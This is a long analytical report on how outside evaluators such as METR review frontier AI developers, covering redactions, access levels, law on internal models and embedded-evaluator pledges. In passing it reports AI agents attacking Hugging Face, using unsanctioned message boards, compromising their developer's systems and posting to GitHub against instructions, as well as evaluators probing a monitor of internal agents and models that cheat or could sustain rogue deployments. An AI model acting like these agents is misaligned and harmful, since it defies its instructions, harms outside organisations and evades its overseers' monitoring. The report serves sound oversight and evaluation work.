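A reviewer who starts from the developer's argument may overlook a risk that the developer left out. METR tried to guard against this. It noted, for instance, that Anthropic's case should have stated the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards against sabotage.

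METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its May review of the section on automated research, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought Anthropic's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. In its review of the August edition, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. More urgently, it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

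### Investigating the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's terms

An investigator who arrives after an incident can study what the models did instead of guessing what they might do, but the company involved still controls most of the evidence. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the attack on Hugging Face but restricted the dates they could look at (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

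METR reports that OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July 2026, although almost all the data came from 7 July or later. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and the effect of the test they were taking. OpenAI had asked for the question about the test, which was sensible to investigate but also the most likely of the seven to draw attention away from the models and the company's safeguards.

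METR did not investigate the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. The inquiry is good evidence of how the agents behaved during one week in July, but it can't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

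Within those limits, the investigators' access improved over time. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. A sample chosen that way would exaggerate how many agents took part. OpenAI then invited the three investigators back twice, for a total of six days, and gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by whether an agent had used the main message board. They also interviewed nine researchers in some depth.

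To check how complete this second set was, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agents that had written them. From this and other checks, it estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the main week. The method relies on OpenAI's copy of the board being complete, but it is much better than accepting OpenAI's description of the transcripts. If the inquiry had ended after two days, METR would have had to publish without this check.

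The investigators could not run the research model or search its training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. OpenAI did provide interviews and most of the transcripts, which METR also required for a proper investigation, according to The Decoder. A member of the public would have had neither the interviews nor the transcripts, and could have tested only GPT-5.6 Sol with its production safeguards.

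OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. It also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR had not seen OpenAI's own report before publication and did not vouch for it. Having both accounts was useful because OpenAI's report, as Forlini points out, omitted the prompt given to the agents, while METR wrote that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified flaw.

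### What readers have to take on trust

The companies had different powers over what METR published:

| Review | What the company could do | Period or models covered | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Withhold its non-public information or leave the project silently | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 19 May 2026 |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review | Redact information or veto the whole review | Opus 4.6 | 12 March 2026 |
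| Hugging Face inquiry | Redact non-public information | Mostly 7 to 13 July 2026 | 26 August 2026 |
| Review of the August risk report | Redact non-public information | Models of 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 |

A veto can bias the published record even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften a criticism to get it published. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR reports that Anthropic's only redaction led METR to rephrase one minor issue but did not affect its major conclusions. METR wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

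METR dropped the veto for the Frontier Risk Report but let companies withdraw without public disclosure. Readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left after an embarrassing finding, so the four companies in the report may be the ones with the least to hide.

METR could test some of its findings itself, such as how often a model cheated. Other evidence came from the companies' statements, and METR had limited ability to check whether a company had left something out. It could compare a company's answers with incidents, system cards and its own tests to help catch clumsy lies, but this might not reveal information that the company had carefully omitted.

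A company could also fail to share its strongest model. Each participant was supposed to provide its most capable internal models, but a tester can't tell from one model's answers whether a better one exists. Anthropic started using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February, eight days into the assessment period. 80,000 Hours notes that METR doesn't say whether Mythos Preview was among the models it tested, so readers can't tell whether the findings on means cover the strongest model Anthropic had for most of that period. This omission isn't evidence that Anthropic withheld the model.

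METR's dependence on the companies is another reason for caution. METR says it needs good working relationships with them and that this affected some of its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A reader of the summary commented that the evaluator is the more dependent party in the relationship.

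METR replies that it stands by its conclusions despite these problems, and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and the public. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it free access and tokens (credit for running their models). METR also states at the start of its reports whether redactions removed anything important to its conclusions. For the Frontier Risk Report, it said they had not, except where the text noted otherwise. This statement is useful, but METR decided which redactions were important enough to mention, and it admits that companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text.

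### When the best evidence is secret

The redactions were far heavier in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

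The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. This estimate came from informal polls and interviews, so it is much weaker evidence than the index.

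A tester with access only to released models would probably have missed the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the same rate of progress as before, but that the results for unreleased models make this explanation untenable. A careful reader of Anthropic's documents would have been less surprised, since one of its system cards had already estimated an acceleration of about 1.7 times.

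Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. Publishing the details that would most help the public judge this risk might therefore also increase it.

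In September, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside experts' judgements were not enough. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor can simply verify. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't use it to find mistakes in a reviewer's reasoning or to develop better standards.

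METR's own account supports her argument. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent reviewer might have read it differently. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Redacting a measurement that has only one reasonable interpretation does less harm, because readers need to trust only that the reviewer reported it honestly.

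Anthropic has since given METR more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space, and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

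This arrangement should make it harder for Anthropic to hide a stronger model, because METR's staff no longer have to wait for the company to hand one over. It isn't yet clear whether less evidence will stay secret. The heavy redactions in the November assessment don't show how the new rules will work, because that assessment began before the arrangement and was separate from it.

### Reviews that describe last season's models

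METR published the Frontier Risk Report 64 days after the assessment period ended. If Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their pre-October 2025 rate, they progressed as much in those 64 days as they previously would have in about 122. METR concluded that agents couldn't sustain a rogue deployment, but it didn't intend that conclusion to hold for long, because it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months.

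Reviews of a developer's own report can take even longer, because the developer has to write the report first. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. When METR published its review of that section in May, Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for more than ten weeks. The review of the August risk report appeared 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training at least two more unreleased models in that time.

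An old review is still useful for judging whether a developer's methods and reasoning were sound. For example, METR's criticism of the 16-person survey would apply to a similar survey about a newer model. A review's conclusions about what agents could not do go out of date much faster. METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. Until it does, the spring report is not good evidence that current internal agents cannot keep a rogue deployment going.

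## Deciding what access and disclosure to ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access to make such requests more precise. Each level covers access to the model, information about it, and time for evaluation.

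| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompting before release; checkpoints; helpful-only variants; raw chains of thought; classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over sampling; the probabilities of output tokens; the classifiers' responses | Full access to activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective; classifiers to test by themselves |
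| Information | System prompt; tools and permissions; outline of the training topics; statements about the developer's own results; list and performance of safeguards | Run-time settings; connections to tools and data; how the developer ran its own tests | Detailed contents of the training data; design of the harness; full test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
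| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues call level 1 *black-box* access because the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. Level 1 still provides far more access than a customer gets. Level 2 is *grey-box* access, with a limited view of the model's internals, and level 3 is *white-box* access, with a full view.

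Few outside tests reach even level 1, because evaluators rarely get 20 business days. When testing does run that long, the version evaluators receive on the first day can differ considerably from the one customers get. Evaluators should therefore also ask for a few days with the release candidate to repeat the most important tests.

Token probabilities, which become available at level 2, can save an evaluator many requests. Suppose a model picks the correct answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers needs about 320 of them to estimate that rate to within five percentage points, while one who sees the probability of each possible answer can get the rate from a single request. The method is less useful when the model reasons at length before answering, because the probabilities then depend on the particular reasoning it wrote.

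### The dispute over deeper access

The levels build on a 2024 argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which prompts they think of. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off). Later experiments by Che and colleagues support the argument, because tampering recovered far more suppressed knowledge than prompting did.

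However, the evidence for level 3 comes from open-weight models. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research also says it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test. An evaluator with the weights can create more settings, but not all the ones in which people will use the model.

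Developers have several reasons to limit access. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and someone with activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. A malicious evaluator could ask a helpful-only variant for help with a real cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Developers would also have to supervise visitors and might have to delay the release.

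The worry about theft is reasonable, because a small nonprofit that holds a frontier company's secrets is an attractive target. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Tighter security doesn't resolve that conflict, because the developer is worried about what the evaluator will publish.

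### Sharing a model without handing it over

Most proposals let evaluators work on a model while its weights stay with the developer. An API can let them fine-tune the model or view its activations on the developer's servers. For more sensitive material, evaluators can work on the developer's premises, reading documents in a secure room or running tests while staff watch. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already use such measures, along with accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file a visitor opens, and rules that give each person only the information they need. A staff liaison can reduce the burden on other employees.

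Some cryptographic and hardware methods would let an evaluator run an agreed calculation on data they never see. These methods could eventually make it much easier to examine training data, but they are still too inefficient for reliable use on very large computations.

Government institutes are another option. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK and US institutes several versions of their safeguards, and details such as known vulnerabilities and classifier scores. An institute is less likely than a private evaluator to be working for a rival. But an institute can also lose control of a test, as UK AISI did in July 2026 when its agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

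Charnock and colleagues think level 2 is clearly within reach for frontier companies. I find this convincing for access to the model, since developers have already offered each of the main elements to some outsiders. Level 3 would be riskier for a company to provide, and an evaluator with only a week could hardly use it. It would usually be better to bargain for extra time or a helpful-only variant.

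### What the law requires for internal models

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how several laws and proposals treat models that a company uses only internally. The table gives the paper's reading of them as of January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so anyone relying on these details should check the current text.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
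|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, but terms such as "extensively" have no definition | Yes, with the same undefined terms | Apparently, when a company puts a system into service for its own use; systems solely for scientific research are exempt |
| Regular reporting | Quarterly summaries of internal use | Quarterly summaries of internal use | A general safety framework; a detailed report only when a model goes on the market |
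| Incident reporting | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Serious incidents at any stage of the model's life |

California and New York require developers to give regulators confidential summaries of risk, which contain the developers' conclusions but not the test data behind them. The public gets less information. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on it. They don't have to publish a report on a model they keep internal.

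No provision in Kwon and Casper's comparison gives outside evaluators the right to test a model that its developer never releases. Neither New York's law nor California's provides a way to independently verify what developers report. New York requires developers to register, but not to list their internal models. California protects certain employees who report problems, and their reports may be the regulator's best chance of learning about a model that a company has left out. Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits from 2028, which would be a large improvement if auditors can examine internal models as well as public ones.

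The EU code is the most useful of these rules for someone who wants a version without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring developers who sign it to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, together with their chains of thought, for monitoring risks after release. They infer that developers probably need to do the same for assessments before release, because the cost and the security risk are similar. Their inference is sensible, but a developer could reply that the measure is about monitoring models already on the market. The inference is weaker still for a model the company doesn't plan to sell.

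### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper identify three ways in which an internal model can escape oversight.

The first is unclear scope. A company may call a model "research" while its staff use it every day to write production code. If the law exempts research or covers only "extensive" use without defining it, the company largely decides for itself whether the rules apply.

The second gap comes from rules that assume products stay fixed. A public model has release dates, and customers complain if it changes without warning. A company can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time. Neither state law specifies which changes require a new disclosure before the next report. The EU code requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the developer judges which changes are material.

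Quarterly reports are slow compared with the time that models now spend in internal use. Anthropic used Claude Mythos internally for at least six weeks before it announced a preview. If a company files a report every 13 weeks, and a six-week period of internal use starts at a random point between filings, the chance that no filing falls within that period is

1 − 6/13 ≈ 54%.

More often than not, then, the regulator would read about the model only after the company had announced it.

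The third gap is that regulators don't know what to ask about. Outsiders have almost no evidence about an internal model unless something goes wrong, because it doesn't produce the complaints, press coverage and independent tests that a public model does. A proposed US federal law would let regulators request code and weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate.

Deadlines for reporting incidents help with this third gap. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose that its long-horizon model had posted to GitHub against instructions. A 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to tell the regulator much sooner, though not the public, and only if the post met the legal definition of an incident.

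### What OpenAI told a survey in 2025

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, surveyed companies about their safety practices and asked whether they had commissioned outside tests before release. OpenAI said it had, and that assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. It named the assessors as the UK and US government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI has also said it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4.

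Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says instead that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. The two accounts differ on how early the tested versions were, but both describe tests of a product that was about to go on sale. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It would not have included the research model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release that model.

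OpenAI's current programme is broader than the practice it described in 2025. The assessments it announced in November 2026 focus on models during training and internal use. But outsiders get less access to staff and records than OpenAI had led people to expect.

### The September pledges at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to his company. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

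Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. I think they are right, because an evaluator with a much larger contract at stake has an obvious reason to go easy on the company, even if nobody asks it to.

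METR is a better choice on this point because it accepts no payment for risk assessments. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should make it easier for METR to refuse bad terms.

Only METR has employee-like access, however. According to Reuters, Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
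- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact some material, but they can challenge the redactions in public.
- The third adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

SecureBio is in the first tier for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. So not all of Anthropic's evaluators can publish freely, although METR's team largely can.

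Some reviews that appeared after the announcement still followed older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. Not everything METR now publishes about Anthropic rests on employee-like access, so readers should check the terms of each review.

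### The September pledges at OpenAI

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published four priority areas and seven principles for safety assessors, including time for the company to fix findings before they are published.

In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, interviews with staff would be much less useful, whatever the reason for the firings.

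That month, OpenAI let a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spend three weeks trying to get past the system that monitors its internal agents. METR reports that they found several novel vulnerabilities. METR had previously done such work only at Anthropic.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, which gives an outside company some of the white-box access that nobody had tried on a closed model by January. However, Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers,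 so its work is closer to consulting than an independent audit.

The table compares the arrangements with the most detailed published terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records |
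| Staff | METR asked for private interviews; Anthropic has said embedded evaluators can speak with staff | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can question them publicly | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps careless remarks from being published as findings, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the testimony most likely to embarrass it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a useful safeguard from Apollo's terms, which allow Apollo to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

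Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that nobody can read the company's internal Slack and that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

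Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further than Von Arx. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to check the article's claims, but OpenAI itself acknowledged one of them, that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

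METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, so "doesn't look independent at all" is too harsh a description of their work. Still, OpenAI has not given anyone the employee-like access that Altman promised, while Anthropic has given it to one evaluator, with exceptions.

### A request to test an internal model for cyberattacks

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, has a new internal model, and an evaluator wants to know whether it can carry out a cyberattack. The evaluator should first choose a precise capability question, such as whether the model can break into a defended company network when no safeguards restrict the model. The evaluator would need different records to find out whether the model would do this unasked or could get past the developer's monitoring.

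For the capability question, the request could look like this:

| Item | What to ask for | Fallback if the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The strongest checkpoint that staff use, its identifier, and a helpful-only variant made from it | The ordinary model, with a count of every refusal |
| Later training | Notice of any changes, and a short retest if a stronger checkpoint appears | Permission to publish the identifier and date of the version tested |
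| Safeguards | All classifiers off, and a list of anything still running | A log of every block |
| Harness | The company's best one for cyber tasks, with subagents and the largest reasoning budget | The evaluator's own harness, plus the company's scores with its best one |
| Fine-tuning | Permission to train a copy on cyber tasks | Training by the company to the evaluator's specification |
| Time | At least 20 business days, with enough computing power for hundreds of long attempts | Fewer kinds of task, with many attempts at each |
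| Records | Raw reasoning, tool logs, and all the company's own cyber results for this model | Supervised reading on the company's premises |
| Publication | The right to publish without approval, subject to a short list of permitted redactions | The right to say publicly what the company withheld |

Most of this falls within level 1, but fine-tuning is in level 2 and the company's full test records are in level 3. The evaluator doesn't need gradients or training data for this question, and leaving them out of the request removes two of the developer's best reasons to refuse.

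The test needs a simulated network with no route to the internet, and somebody should try to escape it before anyone turns off the classifiers. Every task should have a known solution, because impossible tasks contributed to OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Running an older model with published scores in the same setup would also help. If it scores far below its published results, the harness or the tasks are probably at fault, and a failure by the new model would mean little.

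The amount of time matters more than it may seem. Astra needed 29 hours for its first success against a web browser. If each attempt at a comparable task takes that long, and the evaluator can run only one at a time, a week allows five attempts. Should all five fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%.

The evaluator would learn almost nothing from that result. In twenty business days, or about four calendar weeks, the evaluator could make 23 attempts, which would give an upper bound of about 12%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 attempts, with 13 running at once for the whole four weeks. An evaluator should therefore negotiate for computing power as well as time.

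The evaluator should also ask the company for two signed statements, one confirming that staff have no stronger model for cyber tasks than the one tested, and another confirming that the company's own results don't contradict the evaluator's findings. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once gave METR the second kind of confirmation. Neither statement reveals trade secrets, and a company's refusal to sign either one is a good reason to investigate further.

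The developer and evaluator should agree on publication terms before the first test, when neither knows whether the results will be embarrassing. The developer can reasonably ask the evaluator to withhold working exploits and to allow time for repairs. The evaluator should insist on a fixed deadline for those repairs, because otherwise the developer could delay the report indefinitely by leaving one flaw unfixed. The contract should also let the evaluator disclose that an assessment took place, even if the developer ends it early. In METR's four-company review, a participant could have withdrawn without readers finding out.
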